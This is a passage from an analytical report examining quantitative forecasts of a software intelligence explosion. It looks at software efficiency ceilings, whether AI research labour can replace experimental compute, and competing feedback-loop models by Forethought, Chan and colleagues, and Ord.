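| More data | People don't live long enough to train their brains fully | 10–100,000 | 1–5 |
| More relevant data | An expert spends at most eight hours a day on focused, relevant learning | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| Better data | AI could prepare better teaching material, including examples of superhuman work | 3–300 | 0.5–2.5 |
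| Fewer physical constraints | Signals in the brain are slow, and each synapse adjusts only to its surroundings | 3–100 | 0.5–2 |
| Human variation | Combining the best mutations might add more than 100 IQ points | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| Better learning algorithms | Evolution searches blindly, and the genome holds only about 10⁹ bits | 3–30 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Coordination | Copies of an AI could share their internal states instead of talking | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
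| All seven multiplied | | 7,290 to 9 × 10¹³ | 3.9–14 |

Forethought lowered the upper end from 14 orders of magnitude to 10 because it considered 14 extremely high and thought it might have counted some gains twice. Adding the gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude gives a total of 6 to 16, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress.

The paper originally gave the upper end of the product as 12 orders of magnitude. When a reader pointed out that the factors multiply to 14, Davidson corrected the product but kept the final upper estimate at 10 for the time being. The deduction for double counting therefore doubled from two orders of magnitude to four without a new argument. Double counting would also make the lower end too high, but the authors left that at 4.

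Multiplying all the lowest values together, and then all the highest, also exaggerates the spread. If the seven factors are independent and each is log-uniform over its range, their product is centred on about 9 orders of magnitude, and 90% of results fall between roughly 6.5 and 11. Adding the gap between ASARA and the brain would put the ceiling more than ten years away in over 90% of draws, compared with 60% in the simulation. So the list, if accurate, supports a more distant ceiling than the one Davidson and Houlden used.

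But the list is hard to take at face value. Davidson interviewed people about how AI might surpass the brain, asked them to guess the size of each gain and had others review the results. A few of the numbers have some basis. For human variation, a rough calculation suggests that doubling the computation in a person's lifetime learning corresponds to about 30 IQ points, so 100 points would correspond to ten times the computation. The range for better learning algorithms has no such basis. Davidson added it after a reviewer suggested that further fundamental improvements were possible. When a reader asked why it couldn't be 300 or three million, he agreed that it was especially ungrounded.

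The gain from escaping the brain's physical constraints is nearly as uncertain. Computer chips have their own constraints, such as limited access to memory, and evolution could adapt the brain's hardware and software to each other, which a developer with a fixed stock of chips cannot do. Davidson and Houlden say that this factor and the one for learning algorithms could both exceed their upper estimates. Davidson thought that a week of research and interviews might substantially improve the overall estimate, which suggests that little work has gone into it.

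### Is the brain undertrained?

The largest gain in the list comes from a rule about language models in the 2022 "Chinchilla" paper from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The paper found that developers get the best performance from a given amount of training compute if they use about 20 tokens of text (words or parts of words) for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model).

Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as parameters and assume that it takes in one data point a second, or 10⁹ over thirty years. Under the Chinchilla rule, a network of that size should have 2 × 10¹⁵ data points, two million times as many. A better-balanced network would be much smaller than the brain and learn from somewhat more data. It would reduce training compute by a factor of less than two million, because training on more data takes more compute. An estimate from a diagram suggested that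 such a network could match the brain's performance with over 5 orders of magnitude less training compute, but a proper calculation by Tamay Besiroglu gave 4.5.

The rule gives strange results for brains, however. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of data points. With 20 data points per parameter, a saving of 4.5 orders of magnitude means a network with about 400 million parameters could match the brain after seeing 8 billion data points. This network would be smaller than the largest version of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. If the network instead used all of the brain's training compute, it would have about 70 billion parameters and see 1.4 trillion data points. Chinchilla had the same number of parameters and data points in 2022, so the rule implies that it was far more capable than any person.

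People evidently learn much more from each data point than language models do, so the best ratio of data to synapses may be far below 20. A second of sight and sound may also contain much more information than one token. Either would make the brain less undertrained than calculated. Davidson and Houlden accept that the best ratio for the brain could be completely different, but they still find it very plausible that the brain is undertrained, since no animal lives long enough to learn for thousands of years. This is a good reason to expect some gain from more data, but we can't infer from it whether the gain is closer to ten or to 100,000.

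The forecast doesn't depend much on the answer. Without this factor, the other six multiply to between about 3 and 9 orders of magnitude, not far below the paper's 4 to 10 after its deduction. The ceiling would then be 5 to 15 years away, and more than ten years away in 50% of runs instead of 60%.

### Comparison with past gains

Davidson and Houlden point out that efficiency gains of this size would be much larger than any on record. Epoch found that the compute needed to reach GPT-2's performance fell by two orders of magnitude within three years, but found no examples of much larger gains over any period. Reaching even the lowest ceiling in the simulation would take a gain 10,000 times larger than the GPT-2 one. Epoch's estimate of a 22,000-fold gain for language models also exceeds the GPT-2 figure, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for only part of it.

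A reader objected that the GPT-2 result measures the wrong kind of progress. Epoch estimated how little compute could achieve a fixed level of performance, while the simulation's ceiling limits how much more capable a model could become with the same compute. Davidson and Houlden expect much less room for reducing compute than for raising capability, because nobody could train human-level AI with only the computation that GPT-4 uses for a single step of its output. Davidson agreed that the objection weakened the case against a distant ceiling.

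He knew of no data on gains in capability at constant compute, but suggested a way to measure them. Researchers could train the best model they can today with GPT-2's compute, then estimate how much compute the methods of GPT-2's time would have needed to match it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, which gives some reason to expect larger gains by this measure.

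Gains in other technologies have been large enough to make the estimate conceivable. The same reader noted that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, and he proposed comparing energy efficiency instead. The brain does about 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule if it runs on 20 watts. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that conventional computing could reach at most 3 × 10¹⁹, because erasing information always takes some energy. Hardware could therefore surpass the brain by about six orders of magnitude, which is within the 4 to 10 assumed for software. But physicists can calculate the minimum energy for a computation, and there is no similar calculation of the minimum needed to learn.

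### The limits in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*

In March 2025 Davidson and colleagues estimated, with large uncertainty, that software had room to improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, although their paper's summary gives 13. They equated this with about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

The estimate of 12 orders of magnitude uses the same method as the August range, whose midpoint is 11, so it does not independently support that range. It assumes that the first human-level AI takes 10²⁹ operations to train instead of 10²⁸, which makes the gap to human learning 5 orders of magnitude. Forethought then adds the same 4 to 10 from Davidson and Houlden, which gives 9 to 15. The assumed training compute accounts for the whole difference between the midpoints, because this method leaves more room for improvement the more compute ASARA takes to train.

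Both estimates cover only training efficiency. Including other software gains would raise the limit, and Davidson and Houlden include post-training improvements when they estimate r. The simulation therefore includes post-training improvements in the speed of progress but not in the total progress possible.

### How returns might fall

Progress could also slow long before software reaches its limits. Davidson and colleagues find it fairly plausible that a software explosion would slow after about three orders of magnitude, and also that it would continue for six or more. In the simulation, the slowdown depends on the assumption that r falls in a straight line to zero at the ceiling. The table compares that assumption with cases where r falls later or earlier, using the simulation's published rule, the median inputs and a ceiling 11 years of progress away.

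| Path of r | Months to make 3 years of progress | Years of progress in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1.2 until the ceiling | 6.2 | 11 (reached after 10.5 months) |
| Falls from 1.2 in a straight line | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| Stays at 1.2 for one year of progress, then drops to 0.6 | 21 | 2.5 |

If returns (r) stay high until the end, the median run rises from 4.4 to 11 years of progress and hits the ceiling within the year. An early drop lowers it to 2.5 years, so even the three-year forecast holds only if r doesn't fall too soon. A drop after three years of progress would not change that forecast and would mainly affect the ten-year one. For example, a run that keeps r at 3.6 for the first three years of progress and then drops to 0.6 makes about 7 years of progress in twelve months, compared with 11 under the straight-line rule.

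Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives another reason why acceleration might end. Each turn of the feedback loop takes time, and progress would probably stop accelerating once developers could no longer shorten that time. The simulation sets no minimum for it, and with r starting at 3.6 and the other inputs at their medians, software doubles about every twenty minutes at its fastest.

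This is much faster than the highest speed that Davidson and colleagues thought conceivable, at which effective compute doubles in about a day. They reasoned that a developer could implement and test some post-training improvements in that time. Davidson and Houlden count one doubling of effective compute as about two doublings of software, so each software doubling would take at least half a day. This minimum would add only about a month to the r = 3.6 run, and ten years of progress would still fit easily into one year. With a minimum of several weeks, which is closer to the time it takes to train a new model today, ten years of progress would take more than a year.

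Little evidence supports any particular path for r, but when compute is fixed, an early fall seems more likely than a late one. Davidson found the straight-line rule too optimistic when r starts high, and thought r especially likely to fall below 1 if a shortage of compute for experiments matters more as research labour grows. In the simulation, research labour on the same chips grows by a factor of about 17 million over three years of progress and about 10²⁴ over ten, counting smarter AI as more copies.

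## Evidence on whether labour can replace compute

In the simulation, ASARA multiplies research labour by 900, and later improvements multiply it much further, on the same chips. But AI researchers usually have to run experiments to find out whether an idea works, and experiments take compute. Better planning gets more out of each experiment up to a point, after which extra researchers would mostly wait for results. Since ideas also get harder to find, each improvement would need more experiments than the last, and progress would slow down however many researchers there were.

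Davidson calls compute bottlenecks the best objection to a software intelligence explosion and replies to it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Davidson and Houlden's simulation excludes these bottlenecks by setting the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute to 1, which they describe as an important assumption.

### A worked example

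The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. At an elasticity of 2, a company that minimises its costs will use 2% more compute per researcher. At an elasticity of 0, it can't change the mix, because every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute.

The simulation's equation for research input is a special case of a formula that allows any elasticity σ:

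R = (α · L^ρ + (1 − α) · C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

As before, L is labour, C is compute for experiments and α is the weight on labour. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and fixed compute puts a ceiling on R. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function that Davidson and Houlden use.

If labour and compute have equal weights, and labour grows 900-fold while compute stays fixed, then at an elasticity of 1 research input rises by a factor of 900^0.5, or 30, and the pace of progress by a factor of 30^0.6, or about 7.7. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and research input rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.5/900 + 0.5), or just under 2. The pace rises by a factor of only about 1.5, and adding more labour would make no noticeable difference.

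The table extends the example to other elasticities. The last column gives r just after the 900-fold increase, using the simulation's median values for the other quantities.

| Elasticity | Research input | Pace of progress | Highest possible pace | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0.12 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 4.0 | 8 | 0.49 |
| 0.91 | 17 | 5.5 | 64 | 0.81 |
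| 1 | 30 | 7.7 | No limit | 1.2 |
| 2.58 | 300 | 30 | No limit | 2.4 |

r changes because labour matters less as it becomes abundant. With equal weights, 1% more labour initially raises research input by about 0.5%. At an elasticity of 0.83, the same 1% adds only 0.2% once there is 900 times as much labour. For r to stay above 1 after the increase, the elasticity has to be higher than about 0.95. An elasticity above 1 would make r higher than Davidson and Houlden assume, so theirs is not the most optimistic choice.

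The highest possible pace also depends on the weights. If compute has a weight of two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, this maximum falls from 2.6 to 1.8 at an elasticity of 0.7.

### Erdil and Barnett's case

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the objection in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). Earlier work at Epoch had found that a "software-only singularity" was about as likely as not if researchers' effort was the only input to research. Erdil and Barnett consider that assumption "most likely incorrect". They find it more plausible that research needs both effort and the data that companies generate by running experiments.

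Forethought first notes that, among various kinds of software, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. It infers that compute matters for software progress, but concedes that this pattern can't show whether labour could replace compute.

Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research, so they looked at other industries. Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. Erdil and Barnett write that with an elasticity this low, a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved even tenfold.

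They don't show the calculation, and Davidson wrote that he wasn't sure where the figure came from. The simulation's equations give a similar figure. At an elasticity of 0.7, ASARA raises the pace of progress to about 2.5 times its earlier level. Extra labour then adds almost nothing while ideas keep getting harder to find, and the pace falls back to its earlier level once software has improved about 46-fold. In the simulation's units, that is roughly a sevenfold gain in training efficiency, or about eight months of AI progress at the recent pace.

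Erdil and Barnett also argue from the history of automation. Software libraries and AI coding tools have taken over much of the programming in research, and laboratory equipment has replaced much of the physical work, yet science has not sped up dramatically. This suggests that the remaining tasks held science back. However, the evidence concerns partial automation. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code at AI companies, and most of the evidence predates this recent change.

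Erdil and Barnett consider all of this evidence low-quality and can't rule out that the elasticity of substitution in AI research is 1 or more. They conclude that a software-only singularity should be considered unlikely by default.

### Why Davidson expects a higher elasticity

Davidson thinks that estimates from manufacturing are weak evidence about AI research. Economists usually estimate the elasticity where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but an explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. He calls extrapolating that far "truly heroic". This is a good reason not to rely on an elasticity of 0.7, but using 1 instead requires the same extrapolation.

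Most of the estimates also cover short periods. If a factory hires more workers this year, they have to share the existing machines, but over decades its owners can redesign production around the larger workforce. Long-run estimates therefore tend to be higher, and an elasticity of 1 describes long-run growth well. The economist Charles Jones suggested this explanation in 2003. Davidson adds that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks. They could plan that quickly but would still have to wait for experiments to learn which way of working was better.

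As an extreme illustration, he imagines an unlimited number of AI systems working through a neural network's arithmetic by thinking, which would replace the experiment entirely. He accepts that this isn't feasible. It also can't help a company with a fixed stock of chips, because the AI systems would run on those chips and use far more compute than the experiment.

Estimates from manufacturing also measure only the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers would become smarter and faster too. Davidson cites a poll of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that raising everyone at a company to the level of its best employee would make progress six times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who ran the poll, used a lower figure of 2.5 in their own estimate. Either figure suggests that better researchers get more out of the same compute. But the simulation already includes this benefit,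 because it counts smarter systems as additional copies.

Davidson's most direct argument concerns the ceiling. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which corresponds to elasticities of about 0.45 to 0.87. He works out how fast software could improve if a company had unlimited labour and today's compute:

| ρ | Elasticity | Highest pace, relative to today |
|---|---|---|
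| −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |

At the manufacturing figure, trillions of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about six times as fast. He finds any maximum speed-up below 10 times implausible and doubts one below 30. With abundant labour, a company could run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. It could also design experiments better, stop the unpromising ones early and optimise every part of its software.

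These ceilings are higher than those in the worked example because Davidson applies the formula directly to the pace of progress, without the August simulation's penalty for working in parallel. With the penalty, a maximum of 30 requires an elasticity of about 0.89 instead of 0.83. So if he is right about the maximum speed, the elasticity must be even closer to 1 than he concluded.

His view of the maximum speed is a judgement based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could reasonably argue for a lower maximum. Forethought's interviews about the initial speed-up don't settle this. Two of the five researchers gave answers implying a fivefold speed-up in software, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.9 in the worked example.

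Davidson also argues that the objection fails if a company has even one way of improving AI that doesn't depend on large experiments. It might extrapolate from small ones, build better scaffolding, or have its models generate data to train their successors. Each of these methods has its own elasticity, and the company would choose the one with the most favourable.

He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between 0.83 and 1. He writes that the exact value within this range matters little until research labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude, so a shortage of compute is unlikely to stop an explosion in its early stages. He puts the chance of gaining at least five orders of magnitude of effective training compute within a year, on existing hardware, at 10–40%. By the August paper's measure, five orders of magnitude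 is five years of AI progress.

But ASARA, as the August paper defines it, supplies nearly three of those five orders of magnitude on the first day. The remaining two take seven doublings of software, which the median run completes in about ten weeks. The elasticity therefore affects almost the whole simulated explosion. With an initial speed-up of 8 and the simulation's other median values, an elasticity of 0.91 gives about 2.2 years of progress in twelve months and 0.83 gives about 1.7, even with no ceiling on software. The median run with an elasticity of 1 gives 4.4. For most of Davidson's own range, the median case would not reach three years of progress unless experiments need less compute as software improves.

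### Spending at four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of the elasticity for AI companies. In their model, the condition for an explosion depends on this elasticity. If it is 1, λα must be larger than β, as in the simulation. If it is above 1, λ alone must be larger than β, which is an easier condition to meet. If it is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved. In that case human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

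They estimate the elasticity from the choices companies made as prices changed. If a company minimises its costs, then:

ln(compute ÷ labour) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, from 2023. These years add up to 25 observations, although Whitfill and Wu report 27. They measure each quantity as follows:

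- Labour is a company's total headcount, from the business database PitchBook. It includes operations and product staff, whose share they assume to be constant.
- Training compute is the sum of Epoch's estimates for the notable models a company trained that year. If it released none, they repeat the previous year's figure.
- Research compute is always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.
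- Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources.
- The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using, per operation.

With raw compute as the second input, the elasticity is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would mean that labour could easily replace compute. But a researcher may need more compute as models grow, because an experiment on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeat the calculation with the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by training compute, as the second input. The elasticity is then −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero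 would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The results differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Over these years, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If the relevant price is that of compute, they were replacing labour with compute as it got cheaper. But if it is the price of a near-frontier experiment, companies were paying more for something that labour couldn't replace.

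| Variation | Elasticity, raw compute | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these variations as qualitatively similar to the main results, which is true of the near-frontier column but not entirely of the raw-compute column. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the raw-compute estimate to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1, so the true value could be above or below 1. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it doesn't rule out values below 1 either.

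The near-frontier estimate has a deeper problem. It assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute, so every company in the data can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, whatever they cost. If the quantity of an input never responds to its price, the input will look irreplaceable. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed over time.

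The compute figures are also too low. A reader of an earlier version calculated that they imply OpenAI used about $30 million of research compute in 2024, while the company spent roughly $1 billion. This undercount would bias the elasticity if it varied with prices, but not if it were constant. The sample is small, much of its variation comes from one trend (larger training runs), and the model treats all researchers as equally skilled.

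One result counts against the raw-compute version. If that version were right, adding training compute to the calculation should not change the estimate, but doing so lowers the estimate from 2.58 to about zero. However, when both versions of a model are flawed, adding a variable can make the estimate worse. The data show that the answer depends on what counts as a useful experiment, but they are not enough to determine which version is correct.

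### Whether useful experiments have to grow

Davidson argues that compute matters only because it is used to run experiments. Forethought had already pointed out in March that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. An explosion would therefore increase both labour and the number of experiments, even if the stock of chips stayed the same.

If the compute needed per experiment falls at the same rate as software improves, the elasticity hardly matters after the initial jump. Each doubling of software then doubles both the AI workforce and the number of experiments, which doubles research input at any elasticity. The compute needed per experiment also fell in the past, so the historical estimate of r should already include this benefit. Acceleration would be about as strong as in the simulation, and a low elasticity would only reduce the initial speed-up.

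Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but this does not let a company run more experiments if they have to be near the frontier. The same algorithms let the company train a more capable model with the same chips, and the next experiments have to match that model. Chan and colleagues point out that the efficiency gains then cancel out. A company could postpone the problem by training models of constant capability with less and less compute. It could then run more experiments and more copies of its AI, but its models would not get smarter during that time.

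Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a company's compute. He also argues that if the number of near-frontier experiments limited progress, progress should have slowed over the past decade, and it did not. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute in that period, so the number of such experiments that anyone could run fell significantly.

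Two other changes over the decade weaken the historical argument. The number of researchers grew, and larger training runs made existing inventions more valuable, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. Measured progress could therefore have stayed steady despite a growing shortage of large experiments. With a fixed number of chips, the gains from larger training runs would largely disappear.

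There is direct evidence on both sides. Chan and colleagues, who call the evidence on compute mixed, note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs, for example by predicting a large model's performance from a series of smaller ones. More research could improve these predictions, but they work best for making a known design larger, and a new design may behave differently at scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes research by a group at the University of Chicago and reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale are roughly those that take the most compute to find and validate.

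If that pattern holds, adding abundant labour to fixed compute would produce many small improvements and few large ones. An elasticity near zero would still be too low, since some improvements to data, scaffolding and code do not need near-frontier experiments. A value somewhat below 1 seems more likely than the value of 1 used in the simulation, particularly after labour has grown by many orders of magnitude.

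### Data that could settle the question

Most of the missing data is inside AI companies. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, still list experimental compute as a possible bottleneck. They ask companies to publish how much of their research spending goes to people, data, compute for experiments and compute for running AI that does research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures.

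Several years of these figures would replace the weakest assumption in Whitfill and Wu's data, that research compute is always a third of training compute. They would also allow a new test of whether AI labour can replace experiments. As that labour gets cheaper, companies should spend a growing share of their research budgets on running AI researchers if it can, and on experiments if it can't.

To show how large an experiment has to be, companies would have to record the compute used to discover and confirm each improvement they adopt, as a fraction of their largest training run. Spending alone won't show this. If the fraction falls over the years while progress continues, Davidson's reply is right. If it stays constant, the near-frontier version is closer to the truth. Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether software progress comes mostly from companies with a lot of compute or from the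 same few researchers wherever they work, which would require less inside information.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves to future research the question of how a company divides its chips among experiments, training runs and AI researchers. A company with more AI labour than it can use could switch some chips from running AI researchers to running experiments. This would raise the ceiling on progress, but only once, because the total number of chips is fixed.

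Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials. In their formula the mix of inputs depends only on the ratio of labour to compute, so a trial could raise that ratio by giving existing researchers a small fraction of their usual compute, rather than by hiring 900 times as many researchers. A short trial might still underestimate the elasticity, because the researchers would have little time to find new ways of working with so little compute.

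## Other mathematical models of the feedback loop

Forethought's simulation is one of several models of what happens once AI does its own research. Most share a basic equation in which progress depends on the amount of research labour and how hard new ideas are to find. They differ in what they add to it, and their results range from fast but steady progress to infinite progress in less than two years.

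### A tenfold pace in 17 months

In September 2026 Chan and colleagues projected how quickly software progress would accelerate after full automation. They start from this equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of software and E is research labour. As in Forethought's equations, λ describes how much extra research effort helps, and β describes how much harder ideas become to find. Under full automation E is proportional to A, as in Forethought's simulation. Chan and colleagues assume that this holds whether better software brings more AI researchers or better ones. The growth rate is then:

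growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

For the exponents they average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The pace is ten times as fast after log₂(10) ÷ 0.39, or about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. Their first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long training efficiency takes to double. Adding up the nine doublings gives:

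4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

| Doubling | Length in months | Months since full automation | Pace afterwards, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.2 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 6.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 |

The projection stops when software progress reaches ten times today's pace, at which a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks. If the equation were extended past that point, all later doublings, which are infinite in number, would occur within the next seven weeks. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and chips can only operate so fast. The last few months of the projection are therefore its least reliable part.

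The calculation is a special case of Forethought's rule for the next doubling time, with r at 1.39 and the parallel-labour exponent at 1.40. But it has no initial jump when full automation arrives, no ceiling on software and no limit from compute or data. The table shows results from the same equations when one assumption changes at a time. In the second and third rows, β falls along with λ to keep r at 1.39.

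| Change to the calculation | Months until the pace is ten times today's |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| λ of 0.6, as in Forethought's simulation | 37 |
| Parallel-labour exponent of 0.3, as in Forethought's simulation | 72 |
| Eightfold jump at the start | Half a month |
| r falls in a straight line to a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away | Never (the pace peaks at 5 times today's after 21 months) |
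| Labour has half the weight and compute stays fixed | Never (the pace falls from the start) |

The median run in Forethought's simulation also reaches ten times the earlier software pace, after about three months. But the initial jump accounts for most of that increase, and the feedback loop then raises the pace by only about a third. In the projection by Chan and colleagues, the feedback loop produces the entire speed-up, so the similar peak speeds are only weak confirmation.

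The two models also differ on the effect of adding researchers. The exponent is 0.6 in Forethought's model and 1.40 in the other. An exponent of 1.40 would be possible only if researchers gained more from each other's discoveries than they lost by duplicating work, and economists usually assume the opposite. The value is especially hard to accept for large increases in labour.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. If expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for uncertainty. If 2 million of them replaced 2,000 people, an exponent of 1.40 would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, and software would double every twelve minutes.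 The projection avoids this absurd result only because it leaves out the jump in the number of researchers. With Forethought's exponent of 0.3, the same jump would make progress 8 times as fast.

With an exponent of 0.6, progress could still reach a tenfold pace, but in about three years instead of a year and a half. The 17-month figure therefore depends on the projection's least plausible input. Leaving out the jump causes an error in the opposite direction, which may matter more.

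The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, so concern about an intelligence explosion extends well beyond Forethought. But they also include Davidson and Eth, and the estimates of r come from the same kind of historical comparison that Forethought used, so the projection is not an independent check of the simulation.

### The time between rounds of research

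In both models, every improvement, however small, immediately helps AI find the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative examines what changes if the feedback loop runs in rounds. He compares the loop to a microphone too close to a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough that a continuous equation describes the noise well, but in AI research a step can take months.

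Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He proves that capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. Any finite number of rounds produces a finite gain, so infinitely many rounds have to fit into the available time.

For progress to become infinite in a finite time, the rounds also have to shorten quickly enough. If they last 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite, even if each round multiplies capability by an enormous factor. If the rounds shorten slightly faster, with the nth taking 1/n^1.01 months, the total time is finite, and gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are enough for infinite progress.

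In an older model, from 1985, Ray Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The model therefore fits infinitely many doublings into four years. This result requires faster computers to shorten each round of research, and would not follow if rounds became more productive but took just as long.

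Forethought's papers use doubling times, which combine the length of a round with the gain it produces. If rounds never get shorter but each brings a larger proportional gain than the last, doubling times shrink towards zero. Progress is then faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord considers this the default once rounds take time. In equations like Forethought's, however, growth that accelerates this way always reaches infinity unless a ceiling stops it.

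To see how much this could matter, take Forethought's median run without a ceiling. Suppose research continues all the time, but the company replaces its AI researchers with better ones only at the end of each round. The simulation's equations then give these results:

| How often better AI researchers start work | Years of AI progress in 12 months |
|---|---|
| Continuously | No limit (infinite after 11 months) |
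| Every month | 5.2 |
| Every 3 months | 3.0 |
| Every 6 months | 2.1 |
| Never | 1.4 |

With rounds of three months, about the time it now takes to train a leading model, the median run barely makes three years of progress in one year, even with no ceiling. The effect on the most explosive runs is smaller. If r stays at 3.6, three-month rounds still allow more than ten years of progress in a year. But that requires researchers who don't improve during a round to make well over a hundred doublings in the last round alone, which is hard to believe.

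Assuming three-month rounds may be too pessimistic, because a company can improve its AI researchers without training a new model. Ord notes that feedback loops take anywhere from seconds, for an AI that redesigns its own scaffolding, to decades, for a successor to today's chip-making machines. He expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, because they improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Forethought's retraining variant includes training time but lets developers keep shortening it, with no minimum.

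Ord thinks that generation time probably has a minimum. In the explosion he describes, progress speeds up while AI shortens each generation from human to machine timescales. Once generations can't get any shorter, progress continues at a high but steady exponential rate, provided that each generation still adds the same percentage. It slows later, as AI approaches some ceiling. In Forethought's simulation, by contrast, only falling returns end the acceleration.

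His analysis also implies that a measurement of r cannot settle whether growth is heading for infinity, because that depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress. A value above 1 over some period is evidence for an explosion, but growth could still fade later, and a value below 1 could recover. The same limit applies to Forethought's forecast, which combines an estimate of r at one moment with an assumed path afterwards.

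Ord also objects that many such models measure how efficiently AI runs, so they describe an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because developers could also make AI smarter. Forethought tries to include smarter AI by counting it as extra copies.

But a measure can also grow without limit while AI stays weak in important ways. If a system stops making mistakes on one kind of task, even a narrow one, its average time between mistakes on that task becomes infinite. Effective compute may behave similarly. Ord points out that much recent progress came from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Even unlimited compute might not produce good performance on problems whose answers it can't check. If so, ten years of progress by Forethought's measure might bring less than ten years' worth of improvement in some fields.

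Fast progress could be dangerous even if it didn't keep accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before, with many of the same dangers.

### How much labour research can use at once

In the simulation, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by the same percentage whether the starting number is a thousand or a billion. At the median inputs, the increase is 23%. Chan and colleagues concede that economists have tested such equations mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, while an intelligence explosion could bring double-digit growth rates or higher.

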